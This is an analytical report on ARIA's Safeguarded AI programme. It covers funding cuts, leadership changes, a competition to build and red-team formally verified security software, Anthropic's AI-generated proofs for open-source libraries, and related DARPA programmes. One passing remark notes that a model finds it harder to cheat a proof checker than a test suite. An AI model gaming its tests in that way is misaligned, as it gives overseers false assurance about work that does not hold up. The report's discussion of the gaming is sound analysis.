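Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications, which was meant to produce working products for fields such as power grids. Cancelling this phase and the machine-learning award affected about £26 million, or 45% of the programme's budget.

ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both useful and harmful work, such as finding security holes to repair or exploit. The 2024 plan allowed for the possibility that developers would keep such models from the public. In that case, a gatekeeper would have given a grid operator the benefits of a powerful model without direct access to it. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate this as a much safer alternative to selling access to a general-purpose chatbot.

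If anyone can already use a powerful model, a gatekeeper at one company does nothing to stop an attacker elsewhere. ARIA justified the move to cybersecurity on this basis, arguing that it makes more sense to strengthen the systems that attackers will target. This is a sound argument against relying on gatekeepers to control dangerous AI. It is a weaker reason to abandon work on the power grid, because a grid operator would still need proof that an AI-designed controller was safe, however many people could use the model that designed it.

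Practical reasons probably mattered too. The applications teams were supposed to work with the machine-learning organisation, which was no longer planned. They would also have had only a few months with the finished tools, and Dalrymple wanted the faster feedback that software offers.

His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires, and the firewall would protect those connections. He cited DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified software could keep attackers out, and hoped AI would make the method faster and cheaper.

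Dalrymple also suggested that AI companies could train their models on the programme's tools. It is harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. In 2024 he had wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret for fear of misuse, but now he was inviting the leading companies to use the open-source tools to teach AI the skill he had wanted to protect. This is reasonable if the companies would develop the skill anyway. But it could still be misused, and the board that was meant to weigh that risk will not exist.

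### The hope of an international agreement

The change of plan also affected the programme's second aim, international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) had added plans for international cooperation, such as joint workshops, shared funding and information exchanges. In June 2025, ARIA was still asking bidders for the machine-learning award how they would work with foreign institutes and AI companies to avoid a race that would compromise safety. When ARIA cancelled the award, it lost the organisation that was to do much of this work.

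ARIA did not mention that loss in its November announcement, and said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged". Six months later, Ammann acknowledged in her thesis that timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and gave this as the reason for focusing on society's resilience to AI instead.

Dalrymple was blunter in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that countries would coordinate, and that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent. He no longer thought this politically feasible. In 2022 he had expected the method to take five to ten years to develop. He said the work was on schedule, but that to prevent the release of extremely dangerous AI it "would need to have been ready now".

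He gave two reasons why coordination had failed. The first was a large Chinese effort, reported by Reuters at the end of 2025, to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have good reason to believe it will work, so they have little reason to accept a slowdown. The second was that governments and companies consider AI less dangerous than they did in 2024, so some of them would rather race.

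In Dalrymple's 2024 model, a pact between rivals had to earn more than 5% of the profit from unrestricted AI. He now estimates that the tasks suitable for an AI in a secure box, those with a single provably correct solution, account for 5% to 12% of GDP. GDP is not the same as profit from AI, but the estimate suggests that a pact restricted to such tasks would have been barely attractive enough, even if the rivals fully trusted each other.

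The Reuters report appeared after ARIA had stopped the machine-learning competition, so it can't have been the reason for that decision. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to offer the most powerful models only to vetted organisations. Such an agreement would keep dangerous models away from the public, which would partly restore the assumption that ARIA had declared disproved.

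### Fisher replaces Gur

ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) announced Gur's departure two days after the machine-learning competition opened. ARIA described the chief executive's job as deliberately time-limited. The government had just confirmed ARIA's funding until 2030, and Gur thought this was the right moment for a successor.

ARIA chose Fisher from 314 applications. She had founded HACMS and later managed a $500 million portfolio at DARPA. She was running a cybersecurity initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, according to *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025). Lewin thought ARIA had attracted talented researchers but still had to show that it could deliver the transformation its founders had promised.

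Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that the appointment would raise questions about a shift towards defence research. Ministers had wanted such a shift at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. ARIA replied that its mission and way of working would stay the same. Safeguarded AI did move closer to Fisher's field, but its first proposed uses were in civilian infrastructure, not weapons or military vehicles.

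Gur approved the end of the machine-learning competition, probably before ARIA had chosen Fisher to succeed him. The new direction may therefore not have been Fisher's idea, although ARIA announced it nine days after naming her. She may have had more influence on the applications, since ARIA changed their focus at about the time she arrived. In its explanation, ARIA mentions only the progress of AI.

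### Dalrymple hands over to Ammann

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser in the spring of 2026, and Ammann took over as director. She had co-founded PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and led it from 2021. In *New Executive Team and Board*, Ammann wrote that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply to ARIA. She had since helped him run the programme, and ARIA promoted her between its usual recruitment rounds. ARIA promised that contracts, funding and objectives for the teams building the tools would not change.

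In its April 2026 article on term limits, ARIA used the handover as an example of how the system should work. It argued that most organisations assume continuity produces progress, while ARIA "assumes something different". The example doesn't support this well, because the handover kept about as much continuity as a change of director allows. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start and took part in the conversation that ended the competition, and Dalrymple stayed on to advise her. He also stepped down before a term limit required it. ARIA says he served "almost three years", but he had joined in October 2023, so his first three-year term still had about six months left.

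Dalrymple's views had also changed. On 1 April he announced a new project, "Alignment with Awakening", which aims to make AI systems wise enough to act well without tight control. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%, mainly because several models since 2025 had answered his philosophical questions well. He warned that this evidence came from his own conversations and that he could not pass it on. He still expects some dangerous AI systems to appear. In his new plan, a larger number of trustworthy systems would use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and defend together against the dangerous ones.

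Ammann is more cautious, and in her thesis she treats the reliability of future AI systems as an open question that the programme needs to keep watching. Proof-checking tools are useful whichever view is right, which helps explain why the programme could continue smoothly after its founder lost faith in the original plan.

### Good management or a failed bet?

Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, presented changes like these as a strength in the agency's 2025–26 annual report. He wrote that ARIA had changed course when the evidence favoured a different direction, and had made "bold revisions" to its AI programmes while keeping their original intent.

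The decision to stop the competition supports him. An ordinary funder would probably have completed the selection, and a new organisation might then have spent two years and £18 million teaching AI systems skills that commercial models were about to acquire. ARIA kept the money for tools that any model could use. It made the decision quickly but took longer to allocate the money. By May 2026 Ammann could report that the work on tools was fully funded, but she had yet to allocate some of the money for applications.

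The case against ARIA is that the programme's central forecast failed about a year and a half after work began. An agency that backs risky ideas should expect some of its forecasts to be wrong, especially about AI, but the 2024 plan made nearly everything depend on one organisation and set no early test of whether that organisation was needed. DARPA's managers set such tests in advance and can stop work that fails them. Dalrymple stopped the competition because he expected AI to keep improving, and ARIA has published no comparison of specially trained models with ordinary ones.

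Clifford's claim about the original intent is harder to defend. ARIA kept the mathematics and the hope of using AI safely in critical systems, but by May 2026 the programme no longer depended on persuading the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple had presented this persuasion as the way a £59 million programme could reduce the danger from superhuman AI. Verified software can make an attack by such an AI less damaging, but it does not restrict how anyone builds or uses one.

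## AI-written proofs for critical software, May to December 2026

Ammann's May 2026 thesis describes a new problem for Safeguarded AI to solve. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and she expects the same gap to open in engineering, science and decision-making. The gap would leave security failures unprevented and deter people from relying on useful AI. The programme therefore aims to build free tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software and models accompanied by proofs, and to try these tools on important systems.

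Ammann writes that agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example supports a weaker claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. The AI was copying an existing program, so testers could compare the two versions' results. Most new software has no original to compare with, which makes it harder to check.

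### A database that accepts only proved statements

Today's proof software is designed for human users, who write proofs as text files. In the tooling part of the programme (TA1), Ammann wants to replace these files with a database that holds programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects. An AI agent could then look up which theorems depend on a given assumption without searching through text.

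An agent could add a theorem to the database only with a proof that the checker accepts, much as an ordinary database can reject a payment that would take an account below zero. Every stored theorem would be true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound, so agents could build on each other's work without trusting each other.

Each agent would work on its own copy and later merge its results with the others'. Programmers already merge text this way, but the method can miss conflicts. Suppose one agent changes a search function so that it returns −1 when it finds nothing, while another agent, in a different file, uses the function's result as a position in a list. The text merges without an error, but the program fails later. In Ammann's design, the second agent would have to prove that its code works, and that proof would rely on the function never returning a negative number. The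 merge would fail, and the agents would see exactly which condition they had broken. The database would also keep a record of approaches that failed.

An AI finds proofs largely by trial and error, so it needs quick answers from the checker. Ammann wants many checks to run in parallel, close to the AI model, and wants the checker to re-examine only what a change affects. This could make the checker less trustworthy. Experts trust a proof checker because it is small enough to inspect, and these features will probably make it more complicated. Agents that try millions of proofs are also likely to find any flaw that lets a false one through. ARIA recognises this danger, and in its May call for proposals it listed proof checkers among the software it wanted teams to verify.

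The best evidence that agents need such a database comes from mathematics. In 2026 Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that maps theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next.

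This supports Ammann's view that better infrastructure makes agents more capable. Prove2Me also competes with ARIA's platform, since it already does part of what that platform is meant to do, about a year before ARIA expected to finish its own. Ammann's design covers more, including models of physical systems that involve chance, and certificates in the form of neural networks. Those features matter most for power grids and factories, and the programme has postponed its work on both.

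### Why people still have to review specifications

If the tools work as planned, people will still have to read the specifications and assumptions, because a proof gives no protection against mistakes in them, but they won't need to read the proofs or most of the code. Ammann wants software that helps people move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal statements, and that shows them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She aims for a small team to be able to supervise a much larger number of agents.

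Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, recently asked Claude Opus 5.5 to do this part too, by describing one of the company's software packages in formal languages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections to real bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcomed the result but argued that it did not establish that the code was correct, because the checker had compared the proofs only with the AI's own description of the software. They think the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells expertise in formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but tests of verified software have supported it.

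A specification may also have to state how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann, like Dalrymple before her, wants the people affected to have a say in that choice. The choice is easier for most security software than for a power grid, because nearly everyone agrees that attackers should not be able to take over a server.

### The security competition

ARIA opened a £20 million competition on 20 May 2026, the first part of the new applications work (TA2). In its call, ARIA argued that attackers have the advantage only because of how people now build software. Attackers need just one way in, so defenders have to close them all. Attacks work by making a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the program does only what its specification allows, and the specification allows nothing harmful, attackers have no way in.

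ARIA limits this claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. This excludes tricking staff, exploiting wrongly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software, and physical methods such as measuring a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The trillion is a rough guess, because ARIA extended an estimate for 2020 along an earlier trend. Attackers who can no longer exploit bugs may turn to the excluded methods, but ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on those.

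The competition had two tracks:

| | Building teams ("blue teams") | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Planned money | About £2.5 million to £3.5 million each | About £2 million to £3 million |
| Task | Build security software and prove its most important properties, with AI doing much of the work | Attack every team's software and report the results |
| Terms | Research funding | Commercial contract with payment by milestones |

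Building teams submitted a single proposal of up to five pages by 1 July, and ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies a component for six weeks while the red team watches, and the red team then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the building team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. ARIA can therefore set more ambitious targets every two months as AI improves. The cycles also provide the early tests that the 2024 plan lacked.

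Every team must state a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do and what the software should prevent. One of ARIA's examples concerns WireGuard, a program that encrypts connections between devices and that many organisations use to build private networks across the internet. A separate "control plane" sends each device the keys it needs and instructions on which other devices it may contact. In ARIA's threat model, the attacker may tamper with what the control plane sends, try to add an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate device and use its outdated settings to reach others.

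The main specification could be that a device receives another device's details only if both are authorised and the network's policy allows the connection. A team would first prove that this holds for an empty network, then that every operation preserves it: adding a device, approving it, changing a key, changing the policy and removing a device. The condition then holds after any sequence of operations.

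People still have to make choices that a proof checker cannot. A network cannot update every device at once, so a removed laptop may still have working keys for a few seconds. The specification has to define whether the removal takes effect when the server records it or when the last device receives the update. A careless choice could allow the attack in ARIA's threat model. The proof also assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that identities are genuine. An attacker who persuades an administrator to approve a false identity would get into the network without violating the specification.

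ARIA's second example is SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. An attacker can send any data to an SSH server before logging in, so a bug in the code that reads this data can expose millions of machines. A team might verify this code first, then the handling of several connections at once, and finally produce a complete server that could replace existing ones. ARIA prefers such targets because each stage is useful even if the next one fails.

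ARIA also wants protection for the computers that run AI models and for critical infrastructure, where operators should be able to install it without redesigning old equipment. It promises to introduce teams to operators, who can explain how their systems work and may later use the software. Teams keep ownership of what they build, but must publish all specifications and proofs so that outsiders can examine them. If a team takes no steps to sell or deploy its software within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

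### Eight projects for £22 million

By mid-October ARIA was funding eight projects, and it puts their total value at £22 million. The projects cover hardware and software. In its programme overview, ARIA describes targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The overview does not list the teams or their individual funding, but the average of £2.75 million per project is within the range ARIA had planned for each building team.

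Eight awards is more than ARIA expected, and this may strain the red team. The May call described a red team that would deal with three to five building teams at once. Even if one of the eight awards is for the red team, it now has seven systems to attack in the same week. In DARPA's HACMS programme, the red team had six weeks to attack one quadcopter. ARIA's red team can prepare during the six weeks of building, and AI makes finding bugs much faster. Still, a system that survives a week in which the red team is also attacking the others has passed a much easier test than the HACMS vehicles did.

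On 29 October ARIA published *Can AI help us prove software is secure?*, an update from some of the programme's teams. If the projects started on time, the first cycle had ended two or three days earlier. In early December, when the second cycle was due to be in its sixth week, ARIA's overview of the programme reported no completed proofs and no results from the red team.

ARIA has kept the competition open to more building teams. The next deadline was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA first planned to review new proposals about once a month but now reviews them every quarter. It expects to fund only a few more and may fund none in a given round. All projects have to end by November 2027, so a team that applies at the end of January would probably have less than the ten months that ARIA set as a minimum.

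These awards are also hard to reconcile with the £59 million budget that ARIA still gives for Safeguarded AI. In 2024 ARIA planned to spend £23 million on tools, and Ammann wrote that it was moving the £18 million from the cancelled machine-learning award to the same purpose. Adding £22 million for security, £5.4 million for the first applications teams and £1 million for the abandoned bids brings the total to about £69 million. ARIA has presumably spent less on tools than planned, or found money elsewhere.

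### What AI has proved about software

When ARIA opened the competition, its main statistical evidence was a benchmark that Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published in 2025. They gave general-purpose AI models 12,504 specifications and asked for a program meeting each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of a proof, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument.

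These figures are more than a year old, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was in Lean, the language in which models did worst, so the 27% is a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026. A more lasting limitation is that the benchmark gave the models finished specifications, so the results show how well AI finds programs and proofs, not whether it can work out what a program should do.

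#### The zlib port

In SoTA Letters, Ammann's example of real software was zlib, a compression library on almost every computer. Early in 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite zlib in Lean and prove that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original data.

That guarantee is useful, but it leaves a lot out. A program that "compressed" files by leaving them unchanged would also satisfy it. The guarantee covers only files that the program itself has compressed, while an attacker would send the decompressor a file designed to break it.

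A programmer then attacked the verified version by fuzzing, running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for failures. According to the account quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the test found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the other, a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The overflow was in C++ code that the proof assumed to be correct.

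Neither bug contradicted the theorem, and the code that Lean generated from the verified program never read outside an array. The programmer concluded that a fuzzer and Claude had great difficulty finding errors. The proof therefore made the program more robust, but an attacker can still exploit bugs in the parts that weren't verified. Finding two bugs in one examination is a good argument for ARIA's decision to attack each component as soon as a team has verified it.

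#### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

The largest test so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They chose the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests widely used software. The proofs cover 239 "entry points", the places where fuzz tests feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

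The researchers avoided the hardest part of verification, writing the specifications, by generating them automatically from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test includes a short program that passes data to the library, and the test fails if anything crashes. Each specification requires that this program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude had to prove this for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try more than a negligible fraction of them.

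Claude worked on the compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as the seL4 team did at first. The proofs are extremely long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 per instruction. The CompCert compiler needed about 100,000 lines in an earlier version of the same proof system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the total as a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million, much closer to 180 million. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, also uses the 180 million figure.

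If a program has a bug that can make it crash, any attempt to prove that it never crashes will fail, and the failed proof can help locate the bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads files in the common XML format. The fixes may help more people than the proofs do, because they improve the source code whichever processor runs it.

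The researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an open processor design, and based their proofs on mathematical models of that processor and of Linux. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs do not formally apply to the versions most people run. The proofs also do not cover functions that the fuzz tests never call.

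More fundamentally, a program can avoid crashing and still be insecure, for example if its login system accepts every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) explains that such logic bugs break rules that developers never wrote down, and rarely cause a failure that automatic tools can detect. The company's security researchers tried four ways of using AI to find them, and the simplest worked best. Proving that a program has no logic bugs, rather than searching for them, would require someone to write the rules down.

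In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. This is much closer to full correctness than a guarantee that the program won't crash, and it was possible because engineers had agreed on a detailed standard decades earlier. Many components that ARIA wants to protect have no such standard.

### What public money adds

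Anthropic's study weakens the case for ARIA's competition. The company and its partner covered 123 libraries in one project, while ARIA is paying £22 million for eight projects. ARIA's own reasoning also weakens the case. ARIA dropped the machine-learning award because it expected companies to develop many of the skills anyway, and in 2024 it had excluded verified software for a similar reason. That argument is stronger now because AI companies want to show that their models can defend computers as well as attack them, and Keles reports a rapid rise in the number of start-ups offering verification.

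Some of ARIA's money will go to those same AI companies. Teams may use any AI they like, and ARIA expects them to budget up to £200,000 for computing in each cycle. Over the maximum of eight cycles, that comes to £1.6 million, more than half of an average award. The government wants Britain to depend less on foreign technology, but this spending makes it hard to present the competition as a way to do that. When the Treasury announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October 2026, a minister said the country must not "rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The AI that does most of the work in ARIA's competition will probably be American, though the teams can build British expertise in specifications and proofs.

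The overlap between ARIA and Anthropic also made the position of ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, more awkward. He resigned over his job at Anthropic but stayed until 6 November at the government's request, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a parliamentary committee chair then asked for the conflict-of-interest assessments.

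The best argument for public money is that the two efforts prove different things. Anthropic could work on 123 libraries because it wanted the same simple property from all of them, and other people had already written the tests. No existing test covers which devices may join a water company's network. A team writing that specification has to spend time with the people who run the network, and the result may be useful to only a few customers. Companies have less reason to do this than to verify popular libraries, and infrastructure operators with old equipment are slow to buy.

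Public funding also lets ARIA set conditions. Its teams have to publish their specifications and proofs, whereas a company that sells AI can choose which results to publish and benefits when its own model looks capable. ARIA has an interest in its teams' success too, but it has hired an independent red team to look for failures in their work.

Public money is therefore much easier to justify for specifications, independent attacks and adoption than for finding proofs, which companies will keep making cheaper anyway. ARIA's rules mostly reflect this, since it judges teams partly on their specifications and their plans for getting the software used. The eight projects will justify the money only if they prove things that companies would not soon have proved without public funding, and proving that more programs don't crash would not be enough.

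### A new opportunity space and an unclear leadership

In May 2026 Safeguarded AI was still in ARIA's "Mathematics for Safe AI" opportunity space, which closely matched Dalrymple's original plan. By October ARIA had moved it to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". That space also includes Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme under Alex Obadia that builds tools for AI agents to deal securely with strangers while respecting their users' wishes. ARIA also wants Scaling Trust to turn security that people have only observed in practice into provable guarantees, so the two programmes could share methods and perhaps teams.

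The new space suits the programme in its current form. A proof lets a buyer rely on software without trusting the person or AI that wrote it. However, the buyer still has to know that the proof describes the software actually in use, which Ammann lists among the programme's unsolved problems. The move also takes the programme further from its original purpose of controlling powerful AI.

It is unclear who directs Safeguarded AI in December 2026. ARIA listed Ammann as programme director on 15 October, and on 5 November its home page still named her as director for the open competition. By 2 December the team list on ARIA's programme page had only four people, none with the title of programme director: Agustín Martínez Suñé, the science and technology lead; Maddy McInerney and Izzy Foord, who help to run the programme; and Dalrymple, the technical adviser. The same page still carried the spring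 announcement of Ammann's appointment.

ARIA does not appear to have announced that she has left or named a successor, so the omission could be temporary or a mistake. If she has gone, the programme has lost two directors in about eight months, with a year left. Martínez Suñé would be the obvious replacement, because he has worked on both formal verification and machine learning and holds a technical post on the programme, as Ammann did before her promotion. The directors ARIA is now recruiting will not start until May 2027, six months before the security projects end.

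## US government programmes with similar aims, 2017 to 2026

DARPA has worked on both of Safeguarded AI's plans. It began funding safety guarantees for machine-learning systems about seven years before Dalrymple published his thesis, and it kept working on verified software after HACMS. It divided the work among several programmes, each with its own program manager and contractors.

| Programme | Dates | Question |
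|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | From 2017 | How can a machine stay safe if it keeps learning in service? |
| ANSR | From 2022 | Does AI become more trustworthy when it combines neural networks with explicit reasoning? |
| PROVERS | Announced in 2023, due to end about September 2027 | Can ordinary engineers use proofs? |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023 to 2025 | Can AI find and repair security holes without human help? |
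| AI Quantified | Call in 2024, then two 18-month phases | Can mathematics predict what a generative AI will be able to do? |
| expMath | January 2026 to the end of 2028 | Can AI become a co-author in mathematics? |

### Machines that keep learning

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes a programme for machines that keep learning after they enter service. Engineers traditionally establish that a machine is safe beforehand and assume that it will not learn anything new afterwards. Under the programme, they would make a provisional safety case at the design stage, then keep checking and updating it while the machine operates. Dalrymple later planned a monitor too, to catch errors in the world model, but Assured Autonomy also had to deal with changes in the controller.

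The first phase lasted 18 months, and one team paired Boeing with the University of California, Berkeley, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*. In a progress report, DARPA (2020) wrote that formal assurance still lagged behind the technology because machine learning lacks the mathematical framework to guarantee correct behaviour. William Martin was leading the programme by 2022, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. He also became programme manager of PROVERS.

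Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) tried to change the AI itself. DARPA (2022) argued that neural networks are opaque and fragile, while systems that reason with explicit rules are easier to assure but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA hypothesised that closely combining the two would have the strengths of both. For example, a neural network might recognise objects in a camera image while explicit rules decide where a drone may fly.

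Alvaro Velasquez, the ANSR program manager, defined trust as "confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform an underspecified task" in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). Achieving this kind of trust is a harder problem than the one Safeguarded AI was set up to solve, because a proof needs a complete specification, which an underspecified task lacks. ANSR received $9.6 million in 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, and DARPA requested $4 million for 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025).

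### AI Quantified: predicting what a model can do

AI Quantified comes closest to ARIA's 2024 plan and starts from a similar complaint about testing. DARPA's *AIQ* compares current evaluations to quizzes for people, and warns that an AI may answer differently if a question is reworded. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), gives an example of how testing can mislead. Researchers had thought that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, until others traced the jumps to poor scoring methods.

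Dalrymple wanted proofs about a small controller and treated the large model that produced it as untrustworthy. AI Quantified studies the large model itself and aims to predict how well it will do on questions that nobody has tried. Its hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee these predictions.

DARPA set three levels of difficulty. At the first, which covers specific problems, evaluators hold back part of a test, and the teams use the rest to predict the model's results on the held-back part. Predictions should come within 5% of the true value. At the second, the teams predict performance across a whole class of problems and across combinations of skills. At the third, they identify which model design would handle a class of problems best, ideally before anyone trains the model. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, open models from Meta and Microsoft,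 would do better at logical reasoning.

DARPA suggests Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change, as one tool. Suppose someone proves that a model's success rate at multiplication changes by at most 2 percentage points for each extra digit. If the model gets 90% of 10-digit problems right, its success rate on 12-digit problems must be between 86% and 94%, so a prediction of 90% is off by at most 4 points. On 13-digit problems the error could reach 6 points, and the evaluators would need a test closer to that length. Žikelić and colleagues used the same idea to check their certificates.

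Proving the limit is the difficult part. If rewording a question can change the answer, the model's success may change sharply from one wording to the next, and any limit that holds may be too loose to use.

At the lowest level, the 5% target may be easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, and the evaluators hold back 100 of them at random. Predicting that the score on those 100 will equal the average on the other 900 requires no theory, and the prediction will be within 5 points about nine times in ten. A theory becomes valuable when the new questions differ from the tested ones, which is the case the higher levels are meant to cover.

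The target is also loose by the standards of safety engineering. A model predicted to fail on 1% of tasks might actually fail on 6%, whereas Dalrymple's example of a specification allowed a one in 10,000 chance of harm. These figures are not directly comparable, because most wrong answers harm nobody. But a prediction this rough would be much more useful for choosing a model for routine work than for deciding whether to let one control a power grid.

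DARPA separated the people who develop the theory from those who test it, and barred any organisation from doing both. The evaluators use open models but planned to fine-tune them first, presumably so that the teams could not study the exact versions beforehand. The first phase covers specific problems and classes, the second covers combinations and model designs, and each ends with an evaluation. The research institute SRI won a $1.8 million award in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces the company's $3.7 million contract to lead the testing and build a toolkit for it.

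Patrick Shafto, the program manager, reviewed the first year in a keynote talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He wrote in the abstract that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He said he would describe promising routes to such guarantees, which suggests that the programme was still some way from having them.

### PROVERS: proofs for ordinary engineers

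PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) resembles ARIA's second plan. HACMS had shown that formal methods could protect military vehicles, but the work still needed specialists. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) argued that better tools were making the methods usable by other engineers. A smaller project, PEARLS, had also shown that machine learning could help write and maintain proofs.

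The programme lasts 42 months, and HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* lists three phases of 12, 18 and 12 months. Each team that builds proof tools is paired with a team that supplies a real system, such as aircraft software. A red team attacks the systems, and a separate government-funded research centre measures the results.

DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) describes the intended users as engineers with a bachelor's or master's degree and no training in formal methods. Experts can demonstrate the tools without restriction in the first phase, but ordinary developers have to do it by the third, which is a good test of whether people other than the inventors can use the tools.

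Proofs also have to be updated when software changes, which had taken a lot of work for seL4. PROVERS plans about eight rounds of changes to each system and measures the share of proof lines that people then have to alter by hand. It also counts how many kinds of property the tools can prove, such as correct results or the separation of one component from another. DARPA drew confidence from Amazon's work on s2n, a program that encrypts internet connections. Over a year, Amazon's tools automatically repaired the proofs after 953 of 956 changes, and the company called in specialists for the other three.

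A team led by Collins Aerospace, an American aerospace company, began work in March 2024, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that it had put seL4 underneath its own drone mission software. The combined software then ran a multi-drone surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computer hardware. HACMS had already flown seL4 on a helicopter, so the main progress is in bringing it into a company's product.

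The team's tools let engineers draw a model of a system and generate much of its code from the model (seL4 Summit programme, 2026). Collins Aerospace (2026) also uses language models to write specifications for parsers, the programs that read incoming data, because people can inspect specifications more easily than code.

#### What engineers made of the tools

The defence company BAE Systems received $6 million from PROVERS, according to Joint Forces News' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024). It tried existing formal methods tools on its C++ electronic warfare software. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe the attempt with unusual frankness in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*.

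The software engineers did not want to learn a new language for specifications, which ruled out the most powerful proof tools. The software had no documented requirements for individual functions, so the researchers had nothing to turn into specifications at that level. The researchers tried a tool in which programmers add notes for the prover to ordinary code. A five-line program that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of notes, some only to establish that the loop ends. Even then, they asked the tool to prove only that the result is above zero, so a program that returned 1 instead of the correct answer, 45, would also have passed.

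Tools that need no notes had a different problem. Together they produced more than 160,000 warnings, 40,000 of them about library code. At a minute each, checking them all would take one engineer more than a year. The tools also disagreed. The researchers ran several on a small program with known bugs, including a buffer overflow and a memory leak:

| Tool | Warnings |
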